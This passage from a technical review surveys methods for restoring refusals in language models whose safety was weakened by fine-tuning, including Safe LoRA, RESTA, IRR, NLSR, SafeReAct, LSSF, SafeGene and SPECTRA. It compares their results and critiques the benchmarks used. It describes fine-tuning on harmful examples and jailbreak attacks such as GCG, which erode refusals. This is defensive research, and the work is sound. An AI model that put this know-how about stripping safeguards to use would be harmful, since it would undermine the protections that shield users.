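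| Training | Measure | Aligned | After task training | RESTA | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 7B | Harmlessness | 76.2 | 37.2 | 52.1 | 70.1 and 77.1 |
| | GSM8K | 8.7 | 10.3 | 7.1 | 12.2 and 10.5 |
| Full, 1.1B | Harmlessness | 33.8 | 20.3 | 39.1 | 46.5 and 43.5 |
| | GSM8K | 1.3 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 15.5 and 15.2 |

The mask preserved mathematical ability, while RESTA removed almost everything that TinyLlama had learned from training on mathematics. The averages don't show that, after full fine-tuning on code, the learned masks raised TinyLlama's harmlessness score only from 11 to between 17 and 19, compared with 42 for RESTA. Both models were also poor at mathematics, even by the standards of 2024.

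Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) calculate the mask in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*. Their method, IRR (identify, remove, recalibrate), marks a weight change as unsafe if it has the opposite sign to that weight's entry in a RESTA-style safety vector and the weight matters for refusals. IRR measures how much a weight matters with a Fisher score, the average squared gradient of the log-probability of refusing harmful requests. It resets the marked weights to their aligned values, then slightly adjusts the others to make up for the removed changes, using the second derivatives of the error on task examples. Comparing signs would catch the update of (−1, 0) that Safe LoRA lets through.

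The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after full fine-tuning, as percentages. Task accuracy is GSM8K for mathematics and HumanEval for code.

| Task | Version | Safe on plain requests | Safe on jailbreaks | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Not repaired | 80.1 | 35.3 | 43.1 |
| | Safe LoRA | 99.9 | 82.9 | 22.6 |
| | RESTA | 99.3 | 77.0 | 41.9 |
| | IRR | 99.6 | 79.7 | 42.9 |
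| Code | Not repaired | 70.0 | 27.4 | 19.0 |
| | Safe LoRA | 99.9 | 79.4 | 11.9 |
| | RESTA | 98.8 | 78.6 | 14.9 |
| | IRR | 99.0 | 81.1 | 19.0 |

IRR barely reduced task accuracy. Safe LoRA roughly halved the mathematics score, and both of its average safety scores on that model ended within 0.04 points of the original chat model's, so it had probably undone most of the update. Wu and colleagues report the same pattern for LoRA fine-tuning as for full fine-tuning, with IRR keeping more task accuracy than the alternatives at similar levels of safety.

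They also removed randomly chosen weight changes instead of the marked ones, and task performance usually fell much further for the same improvement in safety. The studies of masked neurons lacked this control, and the result is good evidence that the choice of weight changes matters here. The compensation step made less difference. However, IRR considered the top 60% of weights for mathematics and only 10% for code, so a developer would have to find a suitable share for each new task.

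The third masked method replaces damaged weights with safer ones than the model had before. It comes from *NLSR*, also by Yi, Zheng and colleagues, and works in three steps:

1. Build an exaggeratedly safe reference model. If W₀ is an adapter after supervised safety training and Wₐ the same adapter after further preference training, the reference is Wₐ + β(Wₐ − W₀), with β = 0.9.
2. Find the parts of the adapter that contribute most to safe answers, by default the top 20%. The researchers call them neurons, although the mask selects individual entries of A and B.
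3. Compare these entries in the reference and the damaged model, layer by layer. The less similar a layer is, the more likely the method is to copy the reference's entries into it.

NLSR was tested only with LoRA, on Llama-3-8B, using 1,000 task examples of which 5% were harmful. After training on GSM8K, the model gave harmful answers to 53.2% of harmful requests. NLSR lowered this to 15.4%, and accuracy rose from 51.0% to 55.6%. Safe LoRA lowered it only to 45.0%, and accuracy fell to 27.2%. On a news classification task, NLSR lowered harmful answers from 55.7% to 19.7%, and accuracy fell by one point.

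In a test on film reviews, copying randomly chosen entries lowered the share of harmful answers from 56.6% to 46.1%, while copying the selected entries lowered it to 20.4%. Task accuracy was just as high with random entries. Much of the safety benefit also came from the exaggeration in the first step. In a separate run on the news task, 44.4% of answers were harmful without it, compared with 29.9% with it. NLSR barely worked when the original alignment had used only supervised training, lowering harmful answers from 53.3% to 46.6%.

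### What a developer needs

All these methods start from the aligned model before task training, or from its safety adapter. Most also need a less aligned counterpart.

| Method | Models needed besides the damaged one | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA, CSULoRA | Aligned model and unaligned base | None |
| RESTA | Aligned model and an unaligned copy | Harmful questions with compliant answers, to make the copy |
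| Learned mask | Aligned model | Pairs of safe and unsafe answers |
| IRR | Aligned model and an unaligned copy | As for RESTA, plus refusals and task examples |
| NLSR | Weakly and strongly aligned adapters | Safe answers to harmful requests |

A company that fine-tunes a well-known chat model will usually have what it needs to repair it, but someone who downloads a stranger's fine-tune may not know how the model was made or whether it needs repair. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) point out that researchers have mostly tested such repairs on models they fine-tuned themselves. They audited eight public models related to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and found that safety scores were 4.9 points lower on average than the official chat model's, though one model scored six points higher.

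Even with the right checkpoints, it may not be possible to separate out the harm. If the same weight changes teach a task and weaken refusals, removing them undoes both, as Ponkshe and colleagues found with mathematics. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues acknowledge that their aligned directions may also be mixed with other learning. The problem would probably be worst for reasoning models, whose task update contains the reasoning ability. None of these studies repaired a reasoning model.

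### How the older methods fared in 2026

In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested Safe LoRA and RESTA on newer models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B, after full fine-tuning. Some training sets were entirely harmful, and others mixed harmful examples with task data. The table shows the percentage of safe answers to StrongREJECT prompts, with Llama first and Qwen second. The last column shows results for the researchers' own method.

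| Training data | Not repaired | RESTA | Safe LoRA | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 18 / 3 | 99 / 10 | 18 / 4 | 100 / 100 |
| 500 harmful examples | 10 / 5 | 15 / 3 | 8 / 53 | 100 / 100 |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 11 / 2 | 8 / 3 | 23 / 38 | 100 / 100 |
| Summaries and harmful examples | 11 / 2 | 13 / 30 | 83 / 86 | 100 / 98 |
| Database queries and harmful examples | 20 / 4 | 21 / 4 | 93 / 68 | 98 / 94 |
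| Mathematics and harmful examples | 12 / 1 | 21 / 50 | 92 / 99 | 100 / 100 |

Safe LoRA mostly failed on purely harmful data, where it had looked perfect in 2024. Hsu and colleagues had projected every matrix because they could see that training had gone in an unsafe direction. A company that repairs thousands of customers' models with one setting can't tailor the repair to each one. Updates that directly reverse alignment might also pass the similarity test, as in the two-dimensional example.

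On mixed data, Safe LoRA restored most refusals but could sharply reduce task performance. Llama's summary score fell from 47% to 8%. In the 2024 study, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about 29% on summaries from the same source without any fine-tuning, so the repair seems to have damaged the newer model rather than just returned it to its starting point. Removing an update from only some layers may cause this damage, since the layers were trained to work together. *Safe Delta*, a related projection method, lowered Llama's mathematics score from 40% to 2%.

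RESTA had to be much stronger than usual to have an effect. Li, He and colleagues varied its strength, γ, and tested each value on a model trained on 500 harmful examples and on another trained only on summaries. At the strongest setting, the first model's share of safe answers rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, but the second model's summary score fell from 50.4% to 6.3%.

TRACE trains a low-rank adapter while fine-tuning a copy of the aligned model on harmful and ordinary data. After every fine-tuning step, it trains the adapter to restore refusals in the copy while preserving ordinary answers, so the adapter learns to repair many degrees of damage. The developer trains the adapter once for each base model and then adds it to any fine-tuned version. On the mixed data, the adapter changed task accuracy by at most 1.7 points, even though the damage came from full fine-tuning and the repair was low-rank.

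Li, He and colleagues didn't test CSULoRA, IRR or NLSR, so the best methods for editing an update haven't been evaluated in the same way. They also measured utility only on the tasks the models had been fine-tuned for, and left borderline requests to future work.

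## Can refusals be restored from the original aligned model?

Developers can often restore refusals by adding back a small part of a model's earlier, safer behaviour, usually with little measured loss of ability. The five methods in this section keep the task update and add a correction to it, whereas most repairs in the previous section removed or shrank parts of the update. LSSF, SafeGene and SPECTRA take the correction from the original aligned model. SafeReAct and one-example training can work with the damaged model alone, which suggests that fine-tuning often leaves much of the ability to refuse intact.

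### Are the refusals hidden or erased?

Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, tested whether two of DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, could still refuse harmful requests. They first changed only the prompt, putting examples of refusals before each request. The 7B model's rate of harmful answers fell from 45% to 23% on JailbreakBench and from 29% to 1% on AdvBench, two sets of harmful requests. The model could evidently still refuse, but its GSM8K mathematics score also fell, from 92% to 81%.

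They then removed the weights that seemed most specific to reasoning. Each weight got a score

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖,

where Xⱼ lists the values that the weight's input takes across a dataset. A weight scores highly if it is large and its input is usually strong. The researchers took the top 40% of weights on reasoning problems, spared any that were also in the top 30% on safety data, and set the others to zero. Both models became clearly safer. Removing a random 20% of the weights made little difference. The researchers conclude that reasoning training masks refusals without erasing them.

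The pruning result is weaker evidence than it looks. A model that has lost its reasoning weights may give harmless answers because it can no longer write useful ones, and a drop in the rate of harmful answers doesn't show whether this happened or the model started refusing again. Random pruning is only a partial control, since it mostly removes weights that matter less. The researchers also used AdvBench to build the safety data and JailbreakBench to choose the pruning thresholds, then tested on both.

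It is also unclear where the surviving refusals came from. Li and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's distilled models did not start from aligned chat models. The distilled models' refusals may come from DeepSeek's training data or from pre-training text, so calling their safety "original" is imprecise.

### Training an adapter to match a pruned copy

SafeReAct, the repair that Li and colleagues propose, uses the pruned model as a target. It trains adapters until the full model's internal states on harmful prompts resemble those of the pruned copy:

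L_align = Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ(x) − Pᵢ(x + s)‖.

Here Mᵢ(x) is the full model's state at layer i on a harmful prompt x, and Pᵢ is the pruned copy's. Only the copy's prompt includes the added sentence s, "Remember you should not generate any harmful or misleading content." The full model therefore learns to react as if every harmful prompt ended with this reminder, and no one has to write any refusals.

A second loss, L_keep, holds the model's states on reasoning problems close to their values before the repair. With t as the current step and T as the total number, the combined loss is

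L = α [(1 − t/2T) L_align + (t/2T) L_keep].

Training starts with all the weight on safety and ends with equal weight on both objectives. The researchers used rank-16 adapters on every fifth layer (six layers in the 8B model) and trained for 300 steps on one GPU. The table compares SafeReAct with ordinary refusal training through rank-16 adapters on SafeChain. The first two result columns show harmful answers and the last two show accuracy, all in per cent.

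| Model | Training | JailbreakBench | AdvBench | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | None | 33 | 29 | 88 | 81 |
| | SafeChain | 27 | 8 | 63 | 66 |
| | SafeReAct | 0 | 1 | 87 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | None | 45 | 29 | 92 | 83 |
| | SafeChain | 8 | 5 | 71 | 70 |
| | SafeReAct | 1 | 0 | 91 | 81 |
| OpenThinker-7B | None | 43 | 28 | 93 | 78 |
| | SafeChain | 9 | 8 | 79 | 69 |
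| | SafeReAct | 0 | 0 | 91 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | None | 23 | 21 | 94 | 85 |
| | SafeChain | 7 | 7 | 81 | 75 |
| | SafeReAct | 0 | 1 | 94 | 84 |

SafeReAct removed almost all harmful answers and lowered accuracy by at most two points. SafeChain adapters of the same rank lowered GSM8K scores by 13 to 25 points, so low rank alone didn't prevent the loss. SafeChain training changed every layer, took more than ten times as much computation as SafeReAct, and used long responses written by another model.

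SafeReAct may reduce capability somewhat more than the table suggests. Li and colleagues tried four values of α on the 7B model, which scored 86%, 87%, 88% and 91% on GSM8K. Since α multiplies the whole loss, and the Adam optimiser they used largely cancels such scaling, the four runs should have been nearly equivalent. The differences look like chance, and the table contains the best of the four scores. A typical run may lose four or five points. Harmful answers stayed at or below 1% in all four runs.

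The method also worked on a medical model, Llama-3-8B-UltraMedical. Harmful answers on JailbreakBench fell from 66% to 6%, and accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 77% to 74%. Harmful answers also fell from 47% to 3% on a finance model, from 23% to 2% on one 32B reasoning model, and from 27% to 3% on another.

Over-refusal barely changed across four models, with refusals of harmless XSTest prompts going from 2–3% to 3–4%. Lee and colleagues' DirectRefusal adapters had made two of the same models refuse about half of these prompts. Li and colleagues counted only answers with standard refusal phrases, so they may have missed some refusals, but probably too few to explain the difference.

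### Adding back part of the safety difference

RESTA, from the previous section, adds the whole weight difference between an aligned model and an unsafe copy, including changes that have nothing to do with refusal. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, add only the part that lies in directions the aligned model uses when it refuses:

1. They fine-tune a copy of the aligned model on 500 harmful answers and compute V = W_aligned − W_unsafe.
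2. They run the aligned model on 128 harmful questions with its own refusals, and record the outputs of each weight matrix.
3. They standardise these outputs and split them into singular pieces with output directions uᵢ and strengths σᵢ.
4. They keep the r strongest directions and add V's part along them to the damaged model.

The repaired matrix is

W_repaired = W_damaged + α Σᵢ aᵢ² uᵢuᵢᵀV,

where the sum covers the r directions. The factor aᵢ gives extra weight to the strongest directions and falls to 1 for the weakest one kept, while α scales the whole correction.

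Each matrix gets its own rank. Let pᵢ be the share of the total squared strength that direction i holds. The method calculates

H_r = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_r log p_r)

and keeps the smallest r for which H_r exceeds a chosen fraction η of the total over all n directions. A matrix whose outputs concentrate in a few directions therefore gets a lower rank than one whose outputs are spread out.

This rule gives weak directions more weight than their share of the squared strength. Suppose four directions hold 70%, 20%, 5% and 5% of the squared strength. They contribute about 29%, 37%, 17% and 17% of H, so with η = 0.9 the method keeps all four, although the top two hold 90% of the squared strength. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the share of directions kept at η = 0.9 differed by more than 30 percentage points between two attention matrices, so at least one of them kept over 30% of its directions,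 far more than the 16 in a rank-16 adapter.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B after training on task data mixed with harmful examples. For sorting questions by topic, the task score is accuracy. For answering medical questions, it is word overlap with reference answers. All figures are percentages.

| Task training | Version | Safe, AdvBench | Safe, CATQA | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
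| Question topics, LoRA | Not repaired | 4 | 12 | 63 |
| | RESTA | 33 | 62 | 25 |
| | LSSF | 100 | 99 | 64 |
| Medical answers, full | Not repaired | 11 | 12 | 53 |
| | RESTA | 91 | 97 | 27 |
| | LSSF | 99 | 99 | 50 |

LSSF was safer than RESTA in every comparison and kept far more of the task learning. RESTA ran at twice its usual strength here, which may explain some of its losses. On Qwen2.5-7B, LSSF restored refusals about as well and RESTA did less damage.

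A separate experiment gives better evidence that the projection protects general ability. Zhou and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist jailbreaks, which lowered its instruction-following score (IFEval) from 81.7% to 35.0% and its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 68.3% to 20.0%. They then added only the projected part of this weight change to the original model. The resulting model was as safe as the fully fine-tuned one, and it scored 81.9% on IFEval and 68.5% on the reasoning tasks.

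Most of the damage apparently came from outside the directions that LSSF keeps. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that safety has its own subspace, which Ponkshe and colleagues dispute. A simpler explanation is that the projected change is smaller, and the study didn't compare LSSF with shrinking the whole change by a constant. It also didn't test for over-refusal.

### One adapter for many fine-tuned models

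A company that regularly fine-tunes the same chat model would prefer to build the correction once. In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) build it as an ordinary low-rank adapter. They damage a copy of the aligned model with 320 harmful examples, then train a rank-64 adapter that makes the copy answer like the aligned model again. The training loss is lower when the copy answers harmful requests safely, matches the aligned model's token probabilities and answers harmless requests well.

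Next, they discard the adapter's changes in layers that react little to harm. Each layer gets the score

c = max(0, μ_harmful − γ μ_harmless),

where μ is the average size of the layer's internal states on each kind of input and γ sets the penalty for reacting to harmless ones. They keep the top 70% of layers. To repair a fine-tuned model, they add the adapter with one adjustable strength αₗ per layer:

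W_repaired = W_damaged + αₗ BₗAₗ.

The strengths start at 1 and are the only values changed in a short training run on 64 harmful requests and 64 task examples. For Qwen2.5-7B, this means training about 20 numbers. The adapter fits only models with the same architecture, so one made for a 7B model can't repair a 1.5B model from the same family.

Wang and colleagues tested five chat models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on four classification tasks. Average attack success was 32.2% for the original models, 39.9% after task training and 28.4% after the repair. The repair lowered attack success by between 4.4 points (Llama-3-8B) and 21.5 points (Qwen2.5-1.5B). Average task accuracy stayed at 90.1%, helped by an unexplained gain of 5.9 points for one model on one task. Across the other 19 model-task pairs, accuracy fell by about a quarter of a point on average.

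The final rescaling improves safety only slightly. On one safety test, attacks on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 49.6% of the time after task training, 36.0% with the adapter added and every strength left at 1, and 34.6% after rescaling. A developer with no suitable examples for rescaling could therefore add the adapter without it and still get most of the benefit.

The choice of judge affects these figures far more. With the main judge, attack success for the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B fell from 42.9% to 32.5%. When a newer Qwen model judged 2,400 answers, it counted 80 successful attacks (3.3%) before the repair and 11 (0.5%) after it. Attack success fell under both judges, but only the main judge's results show a serious problem before the repair. Classification accuracy also does not measure over-refusal, which Wang and colleagues say developers should check before using the method.

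Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, doubt that one correction can suit every task. They trained pairs of adapters for professional domains such as medicine and law, one with safety data mixed in and one without. The differences within pairs pointed in almost unrelated directions across domains, so they trained a network to predict a new correction for each adapter. On average, these corrections lowered attack success from about 70% to 13% and preserved about 88% of the domain knowledge.

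This shows that separate training runs reached safety in different ways, but a shared correction might still work for all the adapters, and SafeGene did lower average attack success in all 20 of its combinations. The starting points also differ. Arazzi and colleagues used base models that had never learned to refuse, so their adapters had no earlier refusals to restore.

### Writing the refusal direction into the weights

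SPECTRA, the method introduced in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), builds on the finding that a single direction in a model's internal states can control refusal. It writes the original model's refusal direction into a fine-tuned model without any training.

To find the direction r, they subtract the original model's average internal state on 128 harmless prompts from its average on 128 harmful ones. They repeat this for many layers and token positions, and choose the direction whose removal most reduces refusals of harmful prompts. It must also cause refusals when they add it to harmless prompts, and removing it must barely affect ordinary answers. They then change a weight matrix in one layer:

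W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W.

Π is a projection that keeps the output directions most active on harmful prompts. For an original output h = Wx, the new output is

h′ = h + α (rᵀΠh) r.

The added matrix has rank 1, and it amplifies whatever the layer already contributes along r within the kept directions. It therefore needs some of that signal to remain after fine-tuning, and about three-quarters did in the medical Llama model that the researchers examined. Nearly all of the loss came from weaker signals from earlier layers, which fits Cao and colleagues' finding that less information about harm reaches the start of the answer.

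Chhabra and colleagues expect harmless prompts to produce little change because their outputs should lie mostly outside Π. But Π keeps at least half of all directions in the Llama models, so it can't exclude much by itself. In the medical model, the effect at the last token of the prompt was much stronger on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, but four tokens earlier it was similar for both.

The next table shows results, in per cent, for public fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B. GCG is an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to a harmful prompt. The domain tests use harmful medical, legal or financial requests. The last column gives the change, in percentage points, in the refusal rate on 1,000 everyday instructions.

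| Model | GCG success | Plain requests, complied | Domain requests, complied | Harmless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medical | 31 → 6 | 0 → 0 | 28.8 → 11.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama, law | 66 → 43 | 0 → 0 | 17.0 → 6.5 | −0.8 |
| Llama, finance | 62 → 47 | 0 → 0 | 8.5 → 7.1 | +0.1 |
| Gemma, medical | 36 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 | +0.3 |
| Gemma, finance | 66 → 1 | 21 → 0 | 71.8 → 7.0 | +1.3 |

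The finance version of Gemma is the clearest case of restored refusals. The Llama models already refused every plain harmful request, so SPECTRA mainly made them harder to jailbreak, though not by much in law and finance. Scores on tests of domain knowledge rose or fell by at most about three points. The largest loss on tests of general ability was five points, for the finance version of Gemma on a set of yes-or-no questions.

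The over-refusal figures are encouraging, but the test was easy because everyday instructions rarely sound dangerous. The test instructions also come from Alpaca, which supplied the harmless prompts used to find r. Similarly, AdvBench supplied both the plain requests in the table and some of the harmful prompts used to find r.

One experiment supports using the original model's refusal direction. Chhabra and colleagues also found a refusal direction in the fine-tuned medical Llama model, and wrote each of the two directions into the same layer without the projection. The original model's direction lowered the success rate of GCG attacks from 31% to 4%, while the fine-tuned model's direction lowered it only to 25%.

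### Recovery from a single example

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, restored refusals by training for ten epochs on one example, a polite refusal to explain how to bypass system security checks. They chose it from 256 candidates by looking for the example that minimised

D_harmful(π₀ ‖ π) + D_task(π* ‖ π).

D measures how far apart two models' answer probabilities are. π₀ is the original aligned model, π* is the damaged model, and π is the model after training on the candidate. The best example restores the original model's responses to harmful requests while keeping the damaged model's task skills. Zhang and colleagues then used the same example for every model, so other developers could reuse it without the original model.

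The table shows models that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on GSM8K mixed with 100 harmful examples, in per cent.

| Model | Attack success, original | Damaged | Repaired | GSM8K, damaged → repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 93.6 | 0.0 | 84.7 → 84.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6 | 97.0 | 17.3 | 51.2 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1 | 96.4 | 10.0 | 80.3 → 80.2 |

All three models ended up slightly safer than before the damage. The method also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, although OpenAI's fine-tuning service required at least ten examples. The results depended on which example was used: on a damaged Llama-2-7B-Chat with a 95.2% attack success rate, the security question cut the rate to zero, while a refusal to write malware cut it to 16.4%. More examples added little safety and began to lower task scores.

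Zhang and colleagues explain the result by the low rank of the safety gradient. They split the gradient G for each weight matrix into singular pieces and apply only the strongest k:

ΔW = −α η (σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ),

where η is the learning rate and α a correction strength. The top 20 pieces held between 86% and 95% of the squared strength in the four models they analysed. They report that 20 directions are enough to return a model to its earlier level of safety, though an appendix describes a near match at 50.

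Each token adds at most one to the rank of a weight matrix's gradient, so a short conversation about any subject gives a gradient of limited rank, and a low-rank gradient isn't necessarily specific to safety. The gradient from the single example also shared most of its main directions with the average gradient over all 256 examples, with an overlap of 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the model. This finding is more informative because it suggests that different refusals push the weights in similar directions, which would explain why one example can replace many.

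The training was probably full fine-tuning. The set-up description mentions no adapter, the formulas allow changes to every weight, and the learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ is typical of full fine-tuning. If so, changing every weight did no measurable harm here, presumably because the training was so short. The experiment with 20 directions restricts the update after computing the gradient, so it doesn't show that training a LoRA adapter on one example would work as well.

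The repaired models still answered ordinary requests. After a repair, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 7.16 on the MT-Bench conversation test, the same as the original. But such tests don't measure over-refusal. A model trained to refuse a question about security checks might also refuse a legitimate one from a network administrator. In the experiments with selected directions, raising α above about 1.2 made the model refuse many harmless requests.

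### What each repair needs

The table gives one example per method. The numbers come from different models, attacks and judges, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Added change | Needed from the original model | Attack success | Utility | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeReAct, DeepSeek 7B | Trained rank-16 adapters | Nothing | 45% → 1% | GSM8K 92% → 91% | XSTest refusals up by 0–2 points in four models |
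| LSSF, Llama-3.1-8B, medical | Projected weight difference | All its weights | 89% → 1% | Word overlap 53% → 50% | Not tested |
| SafeGene, Qwen2.5-7B | Rank-64 adapter, rescaled by layer | All its weights once, then only the adapter | 42.9% → 32.5% | Task accuracy 90.8% → 91.0% | Not tested |
| SPECTRA, Gemma-2-9B, finance | Rank-1 change in one layer | Its refusal direction | 66% → 1% | Finance questions 68.0% → 66.7% | Everyday refusals up by 1.3 points |
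| One example, Llama-3.1-8B | Probably all weights | Nothing, if the published example is reused | 93.6% → 0.0% | GSM8K 84.7% → 84.7% | Ordinary tasks only |

Someone who has downloaded a fine-tune of unknown origin could use SafeReAct or Zhang and colleagues' single example. SafeReAct has better evidence for reasoning models, since the single-example results are for chat models. A company that still has the aligned model could also try SPECTRA, which needs no training but requires tuning its strength and projection for each fine-tuned model.

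## How far can the reported gains be trusted?

The largest gaps between adapters and full fine-tuning are too big to be chance, but some of them reflect refusals or answer format more than lost knowledge. Gaps of a few points are often within the noise, including several cases in which an adapter seemed to cause no loss of capability. The published tests also provide little evidence about jailbreaks aimed at a repaired model, and almost none about what happens when someone fine-tunes that model again.

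### Wrong answers that aren't lost knowledge

After full fine-tuning on refusals, two of Mou and colleagues' models scored far below the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU. The test has 14,042 questions, so the shortfall is too large to be bad luck. Needless refusals explain part of it.

Answer format probably explains some of the measured capability loss too. Full fine-tuning with DPO lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score from 54.5% to 11.8%, probably because the model began its answers with something other than an option letter, which the scoring counts as wrong. Its other scores barely changed. MATH-500 stayed at 45.8%, conversation went from 7.43 to 7.37, and HumanEval went from 68.6% to 67.4%. A model that had lost most of its knowledge, or that refused most requests, could hardly have kept those scores.

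The scoring depends on answer format, which mostly favours LoRA. The adapter did not change how Llama answers and scored 53.5%, 44 points above full fine-tuning on the same refusals, so the gap looks like a huge difference in knowledge. The scoring hurts LoRA in the comparison with the mixed-data run, which may have gained its ten-point lead by learning the expected format. Researchers could remove the problem by scoring the option the model chose, wherever it appears in the answer. Refusals should still count as wrong, but researchers could report them separately.

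The programming tests have a similar problem. The standard prompt's opening sentence put LoRA at a disadvantage because it kept fully fine-tuned models from refusing to write code. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed that sentence and slightly reworded the prompt to suit reasoning models. Their version is closer to ordinary use, but it widens LoRA's lead without showing how much coding ability the fully fine-tuned models lost.

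### Small tests and many checkpoints

A score on a short test can move several points by chance. If a model answers each of n questions once and gets a share p right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1−p)/n). The table gives this error for the main tests at typical scores.

| Test | Questions | One question is worth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 3.3 points | 9 points at 40% |
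| HumanEval | 164 | 0.6 points | 3 points at 80% |
| GPQA | 198 | 0.5 points | 3.5 points at 55% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.2 points | 2 points at 70% |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.007 points | 0.4 points at 55% |

Testing two models on the same questions makes the comparison somewhat more precise, because both face the same hard and easy problems. Even so, Huang and colleagues' AIME results depend on a handful of problems. Their s1.1-32B solved 12 of the 30 before refusal training, 9 after training on SafeChain and 4 after training on DirectRefusal. The drop to 9 could easily be chance. The drop to 4 is more convincing, particularly because the MATH-500 score also fell by 43 points. The DeepSeek model's one-point drop on GPQA after SafeChain training amounted to two questions.

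Xue and Mirzasoleiman reduced the noise by sampling eight answers to each question. On AIME, this leaves a standard error from sampling of at most about three points, though the test still has only 30 problems. *Safin-1* used 64 attempts per problem, which cuts this error to about one point. It found that a rank-8 adapter lowered the 35B model's score by 7.5 points, a less favourable result for adapters than the noisier measurements gave.

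The number of checkpoints also matters. Xue and Mirzasoleiman drew their frontiers from the test results themselves, using ten checkpoints from each adapter run and five from each full fine-tuning run. Suppose that all of a run's checkpoints are equally good and that each score has a standard error of two points. By a calculation not in the paper, the best of ten would score about 3.1 points too high on average, and the best of five about 2.3. The extra checkpoints would then give LoRA an advantage of less than a point over full fine-tuning, far too little to explain the main result. Picking the best of ten would give LoRA an advantage of about three points over the original model, which has only one score. Choosing a checkpoint on one set of questions and testing it on another would avoid this bias.

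The timing of the checkpoints may matter more. Full fine-tuning of the 7B and 8B models processed eight examples per update, so with the 1,000 examples of the Safety Tax study, the first checkpoint was saved after 125 updates. *Safety at One Shot* restored refusals with ten passes over a single example. If full fine-tuning had restored refusals within the first few dozen updates, the best compromise between safety and capability may have occurred before the first checkpoint. Its frontier would then look worse than it is, in addition to the disadvantage from its high learning rate. Saving a checkpoint every ten updates would be an easy way to check.

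The safety scores can make a model look safer than it is. A model that gives no harmful answers to StrongREJECT's roughly 310 prompts could still answer about 1% of such prompts harmfully. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also judged only one answer per prompt, produced by always taking the most probable next token. A model with a 60% chance of beginning a refusal and a 40% chance of complying can look perfectly safe on such a test, but a user who asked several times would soon get a harmful answer. Testing this way would favour LoRA if adapters shift the probabilities less than full fine-tuning does.

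BeaverTails supplied both the harmful requests in DirectRefusal and the test prompts in the Safety Tax study, so part of DirectRefusal's large safety advantage over SafeChain may come from the similarity between training and test prompts. This overlap matters less when comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman used DirectRefusal for both and found the same pattern on StrongREJECT.

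### Measuring safety together with capability

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (June 2026), from the National Research Council Canada, argues that studies of fine-tuning often choose their settings arbitrarily. The published results for two well-known methods, Safe LoRA and SaLoRA, can't be compared because the studies used different adapted layers, ranks, learning rates, training lengths, harmful questions and judges. The paper proposes starting from the task accuracy a practitioner wants and then measuring the resulting model's safety.

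The researchers fine-tuned four chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on Alpaca's general instructions and on four tasks with checkable answers, namely school mathematics, science questions with written reasoning, multiple-choice science (ARC) and yes-or-no reading questions (BoolQ). For each model and task, they tried adapters of ranks 16 and 64 on either two attention matrices or all linear layers, and tested the results after each of five epochs. They tested safety with 1,840 harmful questions from four sources and judged the answers mainly with Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content. To detect incoherent answers, they also measured perplexity, which is high when another language model assigns a text low probability.

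The judge, Llama Guard, was unreliable when answers stopped making sense. Models trained on ARC learned to reply with one letter, even to harmful questions. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful help. After ARC training, the harmful rate of Qwen3-4B appeared to rise from 27.0% to 48.7%.

The researchers then tested the projection method Safe LoRA. They report only the most accurate checkpoint for ordinary LoRA, but both the safest and the most accurate checkpoints for Safe LoRA. Each cell in the table gives task accuracy and then the rate of harmful answers, in per cent.

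| Model and task | Before training | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA, safest | Safe LoRA, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 45.9 / 5.1 | 68.5 / 6.9 | 49.7 / 2.5 | 67.8 / 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 48.1 / 5.1 | 74.1 / 3.6 | 67.7 / 3.3 | 69.9 / 6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 44.4 / 6.8 | 76.8 / 7.0 | 71.0 / 5.1 | 81.6 / 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 | 75.9 / 9.7 |
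| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 78.2 / 27.0 | 86.9 / 48.7 | 84.8 / 4.5 | 85.9 / 5.8 |

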